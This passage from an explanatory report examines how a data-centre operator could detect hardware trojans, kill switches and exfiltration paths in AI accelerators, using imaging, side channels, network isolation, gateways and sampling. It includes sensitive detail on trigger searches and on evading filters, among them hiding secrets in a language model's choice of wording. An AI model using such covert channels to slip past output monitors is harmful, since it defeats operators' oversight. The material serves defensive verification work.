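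The abnormal groups contained between 21% and 50% of the recordings, because the researchers knew the triggers and supplied them often. Their rule treats a chip as suspicious only if at least 20% of the recordings look abnormal, yet they expect a real trojan to be active in perhaps 2–5%. One of the four trojans passed the threshold at 21%. By the researchers' schedule, its trigger occurred in only about 11% of the encryptions, so around half of the recordings in its abnormal group were probably normal. If the software had sorted the recordings perfectly, the rule would have missed that trojan. It would also miss any trojan that never fired during the test. On an accelerator, the rule could also raise false alarms, because normal work alternates between calculation and moving data, and the software might sort these into two groups.

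Wang and colleagues obtained much clearer recordings by putting the sensor inside the chip. They laid a grid of wires over a 65-nanometre encryption chip, with 1,296 switches that could connect the wires into coils of different sizes and positions. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 20 times better than with an external probe. The chip contained four trojans, ranging in size from 1.1% to 7.6% of its 28,806 standard cells (the ready-made gates from which designers assemble a chip). The system detected and located all four within 10 milliseconds of activation, using fewer than ten measurements.

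Four out of four is a small sample, since a method that caught only half of such trojans would still have a one in 16 chance of finding all four. Wang and colleagues state that if the whole batch is infected, a trojan must activate before their system can detect it. Detection within 10 milliseconds could stop an exfiltration path before much data had leaked, but a kill switch might already have disabled the chip. The operator can't add the sensor grid to a finished accelerator, and if the suspect designer built it in, the operator would have to trust that designer's sensor.

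### Using measurements to guide a search

Side channels are more useful to a suspicious buyer when testers compare a chip's responses to different inputs, a method that requires no golden chip. Skorobogatov and Woods used power measurements to recover the key to an undeclared function present in every ProASIC3 chip.

Side-channel measurements can make an otherwise impossible search for a trigger feasible. Suppose that a trigger compares an input with a secret 64-bit value one byte at a time, and that each correct byte slightly changes the chip's power use. A tester can try all 256 possibilities for the first byte, keep the one that stands out and move on to the next. Finding all eight bytes takes at most 2,048 guesses, compared with up to 1.8 × 10^19 without the power measurements. The search is still practical even if each guess needs thousands of repeated measurements.

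A careful designer can prevent this by having the trojan hash each input and compare the result with a stored hash. An input with seven correct bytes then looks no closer to the trigger than an input with none. Hashing normally requires a fairly large circuit, but an accelerator already has one for secure boot, and the trojan could use it. The comparison's tiny effect is also harder to detect on a chip that draws hundreds of watts than on the ProASIC3, a small, low-power device.

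The operator would do best to start with the test port, where it can send commands while most of the chip is idle. If an undocumented command produces a distinctive change in power use, engineers can investigate that command further. This method is more likely to find a forgotten debug function than a backdoor whose designer expected the measurements.

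## Imaging the silicon

Electrical tests measure a hidden circuit's effects, which may be too faint to detect. A laboratory that opens a chip can see the circuit itself, even if nothing has ever triggered it. The process usually destroys the chip, so the operator of the 10,000 accelerators has to decide how many to destroy and how much it can infer from them about the rest.

### Delayering, step by step

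A chip is a stack of very thin layers. The transistors are at the bottom, in the surface of the silicon. Above them are a dozen or more layers of metal wires, and small vertical plugs called vias connect one layer to the next. Ordinary microscopes can't resolve modern transistors, so laboratories use a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and forms an image from the electrons that come back. An SEM shows little below the surface, so the laboratory works down through the chip:

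1. Technicians mill or dissolve the packaging to expose the silicon die.
2. They polish or etch the die until the top layer of wires is bare.
3. The microscope photographs this layer in many small overlapping tiles, and software stitches them together.
4. The technicians remove the layer and photograph the next one, until they reach the transistors.
5. Software lines up the layers, traces the wires and vias, and recognises each gate by its shape. The result is a netlist of the chip as the foundry built it.

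Companies already use this method to find out why chips fail and to gather evidence for intellectual-property lawsuits. The work is delicate because slightly uneven polishing removes wires on one side of the die before anyone has photographed them.

### What to compare the images with

A laboratory can compare its images with the layout file that the designer sent to the foundry. A mismatch could expose a foundry that added or swapped circuits. The laboratory or the buyer also needs to compare the layout with the RTL or netlist that the designer showed the buyer. This could expose a designer who showed clean RTL but added hidden circuitry to the layout, such as the single extra gate that triggers the A2 trojan.

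Besides extracting the circuit from the layout and checking it against the netlist, Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning the software that turned the RTL into a layout, to see whether it produces the same layout. However, the software may produce a different layout each time, and one modern chip design can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

### A test on four real chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the main public test of checking silicon against layout. The test used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, or process nodes: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, where smaller numbers mean finer features. The researchers split into a red team, which created mismatches between the chips and their layouts, and a blue team, which looked for them.

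The red team simulated trojans by changing the layout files rather than manufacturing altered chips, so each real chip differed from its file as if someone had tampered with it at the factory. Each chip had four logic cells where its file showed only filler, and six other cells of a different type than the file showed. In total, the red team made 40 changes at random positions among 3,410,580 cells.

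The blue team needed to see only the bottom layer, which contains the cells, so it worked from the back of the chip. It milled away most of the silicon, etched off the rest with choline hydroxide and photographed the exposed cells. Software matched the photographs to the layout file, corrected for distortion and cut out a picture of each cell. To find added cells, it searched for vias in places that should have held only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the cell type named in the layout file.

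| Process node | Cells | Area | Microscope time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

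The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, or 92.5%. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nm chip. That chip had only six such cells, so the true detection rate for them could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The software also raised 517 false alarms, and dust or debris affected 161 cells. People can check a few hundred pictures a day, but at the 28-nm chip's rate per square millimetre, a die the size of an H100 would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Checking them at a minute each would take one engineer about two and a half years.

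The method depends on the original layout file, which specifies the type of cell expected at each position. Without it, software could still group cells that look alike, but it couldn't detect one in the wrong place. An accelerator buyer would have to get the file from the maker, and the foundry's confidentiality terms might forbid the maker from sharing it. The blue team also didn't check the wiring, so it would have missed an attacker who rerouted a few wires without changing any cells. Finding such a change requires full delayering.

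### Cells that look alike

In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, one of the experiment's researchers, said that machine learning could probably find the changes they had missed. He and others later found them with a simpler method, described in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026). They reanalysed the same photographs by comparing the positions of the vias in each cell. They averaged 50 examples of each cell type to get a clean reference, then checked whether any other type fitted a suspect cell better than the type given in the layout file.

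This method found all 24 replaced cells. On the 28-nm chip, it reduced the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. But on the 65-nm chip, it produced more than 5,000 such false alarms, because bright specks in the photographs looked like vias. The computing took at most about a day per chip on a laptop.

The red team chose its replacements at random, but a skilled attacker would choose more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues found cells with different functions that were practically indistinguishable when imaged from the back of the chip, and the problem was worst at 28 nm. They altered the design files of a small processor to show that such swaps could defeat its security checks, but didn't manufacture the altered version. They expect the problem to grow at finer nodes. This is plausible, but they studied only one set of cells at each of four nodes, all much older than the process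 used for an H100.

A better microscope alone can't distinguish two cells with the same pattern of vias, so the remedy is to stop using those cells. When Dorschel's team barred the five indistinguishable pairs from its 28-nm design, the chip's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A buyer could ask for this in the contract, and the laboratory could then treat any barred cell it saw as a violation.

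### Changes to the doping

Some alterations leave every wire, via and cell outline unchanged. Engineers make transistors by doping silicon, which means adding small amounts of other elements that change how it conducts. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing the doping of a few transistors could fix a gate's output permanently at 0 or 1. They used this to weaken a random-number generator based on one in Intel's processors. An attacker could then guess its output, although the generator still passed its self-test.

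In 2014, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues removed the layers of a chip down to the contacts just above its transistors and could tell the types of doping apart with a scanning electron microscope. Differently doped areas charge differently under the electron beam, so their contacts look brighter or darker. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, was therefore too pessimistic in writing that doping changes would be invisible to most kinds of inspection, including electron microscopy.

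Dorschel and colleagues agree that such techniques can reveal doping changes, but expect good images of a whole die to be expensive and difficult to obtain. A laboratory therefore has to decide in advance to look for doping changes. If it recognises gates only by their shape, the netlist it extracts could match the published design perfectly even if doping changes make the chip behave differently. A foundry could exploit this, and so could a malicious designer, because the designer specifies where each type of doping goes.

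### X-rays

X-rays can pass through a chip, so inspectors can see its internal structure without removing any layers. Of the X-ray methods, ptychography gives the sharpest images. A narrow X-ray beam steps across the sample in overlapping spots, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each one. Software then works out which structure would have produced all the patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional map.

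Until recently, X-ray ptychography could resolve details of about 15 nm, too coarse for the transistors in modern chips, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. In 2024 a team at the Swiss Light Source reached 4 nm on a commercial chip from the 7-nm generation. The team took many short exposures, which reduced the blur from small movements of the beam. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2025) notes that electron microscopes can still show finer detail, but that X-rays can image an intact die.

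The 2024 scan took 40 hours to cover only about 130 cubic micrometres, roughly a cube 5 µm on each side. A variant called laminography suits flat objects better because it tilts the chip, so the beam never has to cross its full width. *LamNI* describes a laminography instrument that mapped a square about 49 µm wide on a 16-nm chip, at a resolution of 18.9 nm. The instrument can cover at most 12 by 12 mm by stitching scans together, which is less than a fifth of an H100's die.

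These experiments need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Few exist, so the operator would probably have to send its chips away, and Huang points out that someone could tamper with them in transit. Equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory has much lower resolution. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) gives the resolution of typical commercial tools as 300 nm to 1 µm. It describes a laboratory instrument that can image 160-nm features, which is enough to show the thicker upper wires but not transistors.

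### Infrared light through the back

Huang's method, IRIS, is far cheaper. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nm, which an ordinary digital camera can detect with its infrared filter removed. Huang shone infrared light through the backs of chips and photographed the reflections from the lowest metal layer. The chips stayed on their circuit boards and still worked afterwards.

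His sharpest pictures had pixels 1.13 µm wide. They showed memory blocks, input and output circuits, and areas of logic with different textures, but not individual gates. On an H100, one such pixel would cover about 125 transistors. Petrie's 40,000-transistor licence checker would fill a square about 18 pixels wide if its transistors were all in one place. A trojan's 1,000 transistors would cover about eight pixels, and a designer could scatter them among thousands of other gates.

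Huang proposes combining the pictures with a self-test designed so that any circuit able to fake the right answers would be large enough to see. This could work for a small security chip with a published design. It is less useful against a suspect designer, who would write the self-test and could include the faking circuit in every chip. Huang says his method works best with open designs, because otherwise nobody knows what the picture should look like.

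The method's advantage is speed. A 24-megapixel camera could cover an H100's die in about 40 pictures, each with an exposure of a few seconds. At five minutes a chip, photographing all 10,000 would take about five weeks, plus the time to remove and refit the heat sinks. The operator could then check whether the surviving chips had the same visible blocks as the ones it had destroyed.

### How long a whole accelerator would take

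Nobody has published a complete transistor-level image of a leading AI accelerator, but published scan rates allow a rough estimate of the imaging time. Puschner and colleagues' microscope needed about 37 hours per square millimetre on the 28-nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of an H100's 814 mm² die.

An H100 also has much finer features. Suppose the five finest layers need pixels a third as wide, so each takes nine times as long to scan, and another 15 layers are coarse enough to scan at the 28-nm rate. The whole chip would then take about 200 years of microscope time, or two years with 100 microscopes, not counting preparation, repeated scans and analysis. Commercial laboratories may have faster microscopes, so the true time could easily be several times shorter. It could also be longer, since Baker and colleagues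 cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips.

At the 2024 scan rate, ptychography at 4 nm would take about 144,000 years for one H100, if the transistors and wiring are 5 µm deep in total. Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that a stronger beam could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour, which would reduce the total to about 3,600 years. Accepting blurrier images helps much more, because the number of X-rays needed rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, according to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*. A scan at 16 nm needs 256 times fewer X-rays than one at 4 nm, which would reduce the 3,600 years to about 14, but the images would no longer show the transistors clearly.

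Imaging only a small block would take much less time. Caliptra, the published root of trust, has about 35 million transistors and would occupy roughly 0.36 mm² at an H100's density. On the same assumptions, one electron microscope could photograph all 20 of its layers in about a month.

### How many chips to destroy

If someone has altered only some of the 10,000 chips, the operator has to be lucky enough to pick one of them. Suppose k chips contain the alteration, and the operator destroys n chips chosen at random. The chance of missing every altered chip is approximately

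(1 − n/10,000)^k

Destroying 300 chips would cost $9 million, or 3% of the order. If 1% of the chips (100) are altered, the operator has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. That chance falls to 26% if ten chips are altered and to 3% if only one is. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered chip, the operator would have to destroy 9,500 chips.

These figures assume that the laboratory notices every alteration in the chips it examines. If each altered chip contained one replaced cell and the laboratory caught half of those cells, as the blue team did at 28 nm, the 95% figure would drop to 78%.

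The operator also can't practically image all 300 chips completely. It could image one fine layer of a Caliptra-sized block on every chip, which would take about four years with one microscope or five months with ten. To find an alteration elsewhere, it would have to rely on complete images of far fewer chips.

As with an audit, the operator should choose the sample itself after delivery. It should also expect some harmless differences between chips. Huang once opened memory cards sold under the same brand and description and found a wide variety of chips inside. An accelerator maker might likewise revise its silicon partway through an order without telling the buyer, so the operator should question the maker about any difference but not treat it as proof of sabotage.

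### When every chip has the same backdoor

If the backdoor is in the design itself, every chip contains it, so the laboratory needs only one chip, plus a few spares in case polishing damages it. But the backdoor would match the layout, so the laboratory could fail to recognise it even in perfect images.

If the maker has published a block's design, the laboratory can extract that block's netlist and check it against the published one. Any extra gates then need an explanation. For the parts of an accelerator whose design is unpublished, engineers would have to work out what billions of unlabelled gates do.

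Engineers could narrow the search by working backwards from the harm. A kill switch has to stop the clock, cut the power, hold the chip in reset or corrupt its results, so they could find the wires that do these things and trace what controls them. A circuit that compares a 64-bit value with a fixed number and feeds the result into the reset line would be very suspicious. On a modern accelerator, though, many of these wires would lead back to a control processor that has a legitimate reason to change the clock speed or restart the chip. That processor's behavior depends on its firmware, which the maker can update.

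An exfiltration path is harder to trace because almost every part of an accelerator handles the owner's data, and much of that data passes through the normal network connections.

### The disagreement over finished chips

In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify a leading-edge chip after it leaves the factory. They argue that no known method can image tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip. They also argue that a clean sample doesn't guarantee that the other chips are clean, because nobody can prove that two chips are identical. They accept that delayering could in theory reveal a complete design, but consider it unclear whether that is feasible in practice.

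Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the think tank RAND, are more hopeful. They propose delayering a random sample and label this as technically ambitious, not impossible. To save time, laboratories could strip 20 copies of a chip to 20 different depths and photograph all the layers at once. They could also scan several samples in parallel and use microscopes with many electron beams. All this would be expensive, so Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might scan only certain components, such as the security module that holds the keys. They also cite evidence that a narrowly targeted search could find even analogue trojans. (Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, though the Oxford report says that its authors don't necessarily agree with every claim in it.)

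Part of the disagreement is about how much of the chip needs checking. RAND's proposal fits a treaty that relies on accurate reports from one small module. By the estimates above, a laboratory could image such a module in about a month, and the maker could help by publishing its layout and avoiding look-alike cells. Inspectors would also have to trace the module's connections to check that it isn't a decoy. This seems achievable, although nobody has demonstrated it on a leading-edge accelerator.

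Harack and colleagues make a stronger case about the whole chip. Even with enough microscopes to photograph all of it, engineers would still have to interpret the images, and adding more electron beams doesn't help with that. AI tools may eventually make it much easier to interpret an extracted netlist, but there is no public evidence yet that they can do this for an accelerator.

The two groups also have different attacks in mind. Random sampling works well if a cheater has to alter many chips, as a country hiding a large training run from inspectors might, but badly if altering one is enough. Harack and colleagues give the example of a single modified chip that could read much of what the others are working on in a trusted group of accelerators that exchange unencrypted data. A random sample of 300 of the operator's 10,000 chips would miss the modified chip 97% of the time.

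Harack and colleagues would prefer that the parties build the chips together, or use older, simpler chips for the most sensitive tasks, since laboratories can already image those reliably. Older chips are too slow for training large models, but speed matters much less for checking a licence or signing a location reply. A maker could put those functions on a separate chip made with an older process, and the operator could afford to destroy hundreds of them. The accelerator beside it would still be too complex to check in full, so the operator would have to control its power, network connections and incoming messages to limit the harm it could do.

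## Watching and isolating chips in use

The operator of the 10,000 accelerators owns the building, cables, network switches and power supply. Most hidden capabilities need something from outside the chip to do harm, and the operator can try to withhold it even if nobody can tell what is inside the chip.

Exfiltrating data or reporting a chip's location to outsiders requires a way to send data out, and a remote kill switch requires a way for a command to arrive. A kill switch on a timer needs no outside signal, and a licence check stops the chip when no signal arrives.

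| Function | What it needs from outside | Effect of isolating the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration path | A way for data to leave | Blocks it, if every way out is closed |
| Tracker | A way for an answer to reach someone | Blocks it, on the same condition |
| Remote kill switch | A way for a command to arrive | Blocks it, unless the operator brings the command in unknowingly |
| Kill switch on a timer | Nothing | None |
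| Expiring licence | Regular approvals to keep running | Stops the chip |

A command can look like ordinary data. The trigger activated by two particular 64-bit values could receive them in a training file or a customer's question. A data centre that serves the public can close undeclared routes into its chips, but it can't reject every input that might contain a command.

### Restricted chips found through monitoring software

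The operator's own staff may install software that reveals the chips to outsiders. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 restricted Nvidia B300 accelerators that appeared to be in China, at internet addresses registered there, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava did not need a hidden circuit to find them.

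Lava found them through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data centres install to monitor their GPUs. It sends each GPU's model, memory use, power draw and errors to the owner's dashboards. Some owners had left it open to the internet without a password, so anyone who found the address could read the exact model names and each chip's unique identifier.

The news site The Information linked the addresses to the state-owned carrier China Telecom, which Lava's post did not name. Lava could not say where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. It warned that a relay could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China, and that the finding did not establish an export violation. Nvidia didn't deny the finding but called smuggling insignificant.

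The 32 chips were among 4,724 Nvidia GPUs that Lava found at Chinese addresses. It found more than 12,000 worldwide, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, and nearly 60% were idle at the time. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that almost half of the organisations were in the United States, so careless configuration was not limited to China.

This is good evidence that ordinary telemetry can reveal which chips an organisation has and how busy they are, but it isn't evidence for or against a hidden tracker in the B300. An operator whose chips appear in an outsider's report should check its own monitoring software before accusing the chips' maker. Nvidia could presumably learn more than Lava did from the same data by matching the identifiers to its sales records.

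Ordinary software can also let outsiders disable a chip. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter that let an attacker without a password overload the program. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026) describes a worse flaw in AMD's equivalent that could let a remote attacker change a GPU's configuration and perhaps make the GPU unavailable. AMD confirmed that its program accepted connections on every network interface by default. An attacker could have used this flaw much like a kill switch, but a firewall rule would have blocked the connection.

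Servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to switch the machine on, install firmware and control how it starts. NVIDIA warns that these controllers work independently of the server's operating system and often escape security monitoring. In July, Lava found 36,872 of them open to the internet, according to Mitchell (2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). If an operator filters its main network but not the management network, anyone who breaks into a controller could still cut the server's power.

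### Filtering what leaves the building

An outbound filter blocks all traffic except messages in an agreed format to listed destinations. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable so that another machine can record or examine it. Together they would catch crude exfiltration, such as a chip sending packets to an unknown server.

Taps are hard to use close to the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that individual accelerators exchange terabytes of data a second, over proprietary links that engineers would have to redesign to fit a tap. Traffic between servers is around 100 gigabytes a second, which would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues suggest recording only random samples or analysing the data as it passes.

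The link out of the building can be much slower. If each accelerator produces 1,000 word fragments a second for customers, at four bytes each, the whole order of 10,000 accelerators sends out 40 megabytes a second. That is about 3.5 terabytes a day, which is little enough for the operator to record in full. The operator should use separate machines to encrypt the replies after they pass the tap, because it can't inspect traffic that the accelerators have already encrypted.

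Even a full recording may not reveal data hidden in permitted replies. A language model can often phrase an answer in several acceptable ways, and a hidden function could encode a secret in the choice of phrasing. Whoever wanted the secret could receive it simply by becoming a customer. If the data centre sends ten million answers a day and each conceals one bit, a one-terabyte model would take about 2,200 years to leak. At 100 bits an answer, it would take 22 years. A 256-bit encryption key, however, could leak in 256 answers at one bit each, so the operator should keep its long-lived keys on other machines.

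### Physical isolation and shielding

Disconnecting the chips from every outside network makes it hard for them to send data out, and hard for anyone to send a command to many of them at once. Baker and colleagues recommend this for monitoring devices that one country installs in another's data centre, and the same reasoning applies to accelerators.

Isolation is more practical for training than for serving customers. Staff can carry the training data in and the finished model out, whereas a chatbot's users need a live connection. Staff also have to carry in every software update, which could contain a kill switch or the command that triggers one. The finished model is a large file, and a malicious chip could hide other data in it. This mainly matters if the operator publishes the file.

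A chip might also send signals without a network cable, for instance by radio or through the power wiring. Baker and colleagues suggest putting sensitive equipment inside a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and checking that people who leave aren't carrying storage devices. Filters can remove signals from the power lines. These measures are practical for a few racks but much harder for 10,000 accelerators, which draw seven megawatts at 700 watts each and need thick cables and cooling pipes through the enclosure's walls. The operator could reserve shielding for its most secret work.

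### Simple hardware between chip and network

A filter is itself a computer, and its maker might be under suspicion too. The operator can reduce this problem by giving the most important tasks to devices that are simple enough to inspect. In a one-way optical link, for example, the sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. Inspectors can confirm that the receiving end can't send light back without having to understand any software.

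Replies from the accelerators need more processing. A small gateway can read each reply, discard any part that doesn't fit the agreed format, and send a fresh copy at a fixed time. This removes information hidden in unusual formatting or in the gaps between messages, but not information hidden in the wording of an answer. If a regulator also relies on the gateway, an optical splitter can give each side a copy of the gateway's inputs and outputs to check on its own computers.

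Baker and colleagues advise countries to agree on one open design for such devices, keep it as simple as possible, scan the finished units and take a random sample apart. These devices could work with accelerators already in use. Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines narrow-purpose verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked.

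Two rival blocs might not agree on a single design. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each bloc build its own security processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device could lock itself if their outputs differed. To protect the part that compares the outputs, Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside another's. They give a rise in overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost as an example of a tolerable increase. For the operator's order, the overhead would rise from $15 million to $30 million.

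The locking rule would let either bloc disable the device with one wrong output from its own processor. The operator would be better off with a device that raises an alarm and keeps running. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in letting one bloc design the processor that governs the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in its licence mechanism might let the designer restrict those chips.

### Power monitoring and comparison across makers

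Power meters can reveal large discrepancies between a chip's reported and actual activity, such as when a chip reported as idle draws 600 watts. They are too coarse to find a small leak, however. A 1% error in measuring the data centre's seven megawatts is 70 kilowatts, as much as 100 accelerators use at full power, while a small trojan may draw only a few millionths of a watt. Baker and colleagues likewise consider such sensors useful mainly where a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter.

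Timing chips makes it easier for the operator to detect one that someone has secretly slowed down. The operator can run the same job every week and compare how long each chip takes.

To detect altered results, the operator can repeat some work on another company's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest this as a way to notice backdoors that don't activate on both companies' chips at once. Repeating 1% of the work would take roughly 100 accelerators, or about $3 million of equipment at H100 prices. Simulating the suspect chip on trusted processors instead would cost about 10,000 times as much as running it, according to one of their interviewees. The second chip should receive only the input, because a malicious chip could copy the answer under test if it received that too.

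Chips with no hidden capabilities can also produce different results, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The operator can reduce these differences by recording how the first chip grouped and ordered its calculations and making the second chip do the same. This is harder when the chips come from different makers, because their circuits may round differently. The operator then has to accept small differences, which leaves some room for hidden data.

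If chips from two makers agree on the sampled answers, those answers are probably correct, but either chip could still have copied the inputs or contain a kill switch. If both makers answer to the same government, the comparison is also weaker evidence against a backdoor that the government ordered.

### When the declared function needs a connection

The location responder and licence check that the maker declared both need to communicate with the outside. A fully isolated chip can't answer a location challenge, so a regulator can't tell it from a smuggled one. Its licence will also run out unless someone carries in new approvals. Under Petrie's proposed licence design, the operator couldn't safely store up a large amount of running time, because a power failure resets the chip's counter to zero.

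A gateway that passes every message can still interfere with the location check by delaying replies. If a reply to a server in Singapore would normally take three milliseconds, and the gateway held it for another 20 to disguise its timing, the upper limit on the chip's distance from the server would rise from 450 km to 3,450 km. Much of southern China is within that range. A separate trusted box in the data centre could answer immediately, but its reply would show only the box's location.

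The operator could instead give the responder its own link that carries only one fixed-length reply per challenge. If 10,000 chips each sent a 64-byte signature every day, 640 kilobytes would leave the building daily, enough to hold 20,000 encryption keys. If the regulator challenged only 20 randomly chosen chips a day, the total would drop to 1,280 bytes, but a chip would go 500 days between checks on average.

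Cloud providers are less able to isolate their chips if they must use Fleet Intelligence, which sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. A provider can record and restrict this traffic, but it can't disconnect completely and remain enrolled. It also can't tell by reading a signature whether it contains secret information.

Before buying, the operator should ask for the exact size, format and frequency of every message that a declared function needs. A vague requirement for "internet access" would make most of the filtering pointless.

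### Protecting the 10,000 accelerators

One sensible arrangement would put 8,000 accelerators in an isolated hall for training and 2,000 behind a gateway to serve customers. The operator would put the management controllers on a separate network with no outside connection, record all outgoing replies and repeat a sample of the work on another manufacturer's chips. If the chips had to prove their location, the operator would add a narrow link for their signed replies.

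This would block most simple trackers and any high-bandwidth exfiltration path. A remote command inside a customer's request could still reach the 2,000 connected chips. One inside a firmware update could reach all 10,000, though the operator would have to review, co-sign or refuse the update. Small secrets could still leave in answers or signatures.

A timer would also survive all these measures, but the operator may get advance warning. A timer has to count hours of use or get the date from the operator's servers. The operator could set the date three months ahead for 100 chips that had also been running three months longer than the rest. A simple timer would then stop those 100 first. Large orders usually arrive in batches, so some chips will have run longer than others anyway.

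A careful designer could defeat this test by giving chips different delays, or by making the timer act only if most of a large cluster is present. But the test wastes little computing capacity, because the 100 chips can do useful work while it runs.

### A cheat who must never be caught

Some researchers who design verification for AI treaties argue that rivals don't need chips that both sides trust. Each side can use its own processors to check the other's, and both can inspect the simple optical parts that connect them. The equipment Cankaya and colleagues propose for treaty data centres follows this approach. It won't detect every attempt to cheat, but its supporters say it doesn't need to.

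They borrow an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who described a "covert adversary" in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Such an adversary will cheat if it expects to get away with it, but doesn't want to be caught. Let p be the probability of getting caught, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × C > G

Repetition helps the defender. Suppose an exfiltration path leaks data every day, and the defender has a 5% chance of discovering it each day. If the days are independent, the path has less than a 5% chance of going undetected for two months. The defender can also use several imperfect checks, since only one has to succeed.

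This is a strong argument against a chip that leaks a large model or secretly runs a long computation, but it is weaker if the monitors often raise false alarms. If the operator rechecks 100,000 answers a day and one in 10,000 differs for a harmless reason, it will get ten false alarms a day. Engineers who get used to dismissing these as rounding errors could dismiss a real leak too. A trial period would help them learn which faults are normal, and a regulator and operator could agree in advance how to investigate the rest. They would also have to limit what investigators can see, or someone could provoke alarms to gain access to customers' data.

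Plausible deniability weakens the argument further. A maker caught with an undeclared function can call it a forgotten debugging tool, as makers have often done, sometimes truthfully. Let q be the probability that others conclude the function was deliberate. If only deliberate cheating is punished, the condition becomes

p × q × C > G

If the operator has a 90% chance of finding the function but only a 20% chance of convincing others that it was deliberate, the expected penalty is 18% of C, not 90%. A buyer can avoid much of this problem with a contract that penalises any undeclared function, whatever the motive, but governments deciding whether a rival broke a treaty can't ignore motive so easily.

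The argument fails against a capability saved for a single use in a crisis. Monitoring cannot detect a dormant kill switch, because the switch sends nothing and changes nothing until it is triggered. Its use would be obvious, but by then the chips would have stopped. A government on the brink of war may not care about being caught, in which case it is no longer a covert adversary. A single leaked encryption key could also do lasting harm if it let an outsider read years of recorded traffic.

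A one-time attack that depends on a remote command has to get past every layer of protection at the first attempt, which is a real obstacle, especially in an isolated hall. An attack triggered by a timer avoids this obstacle because it needs no outside signal. Even with a remote command, the attacker can practise first on a copy of the equipment, and a chip maker has as many identical chips as it needs.

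Fear of the consequences would still restrain some makers. A maker that disabled one customer's chips would alert all the others and might lose most of its foreign sales. The prospect of that loss could deter a government in a trade dispute but not necessarily in a war.

To protect itself against a single use of a hidden capability, the operator has to rely on blocking the command and on being able to work without the chips. If a quarter of its computing power came from a second maker in another country, the operator would still have that quarter after a timer shut down the first maker's chips. But it would have to maintain its software for two kinds of chip and might have to accept slower ones.
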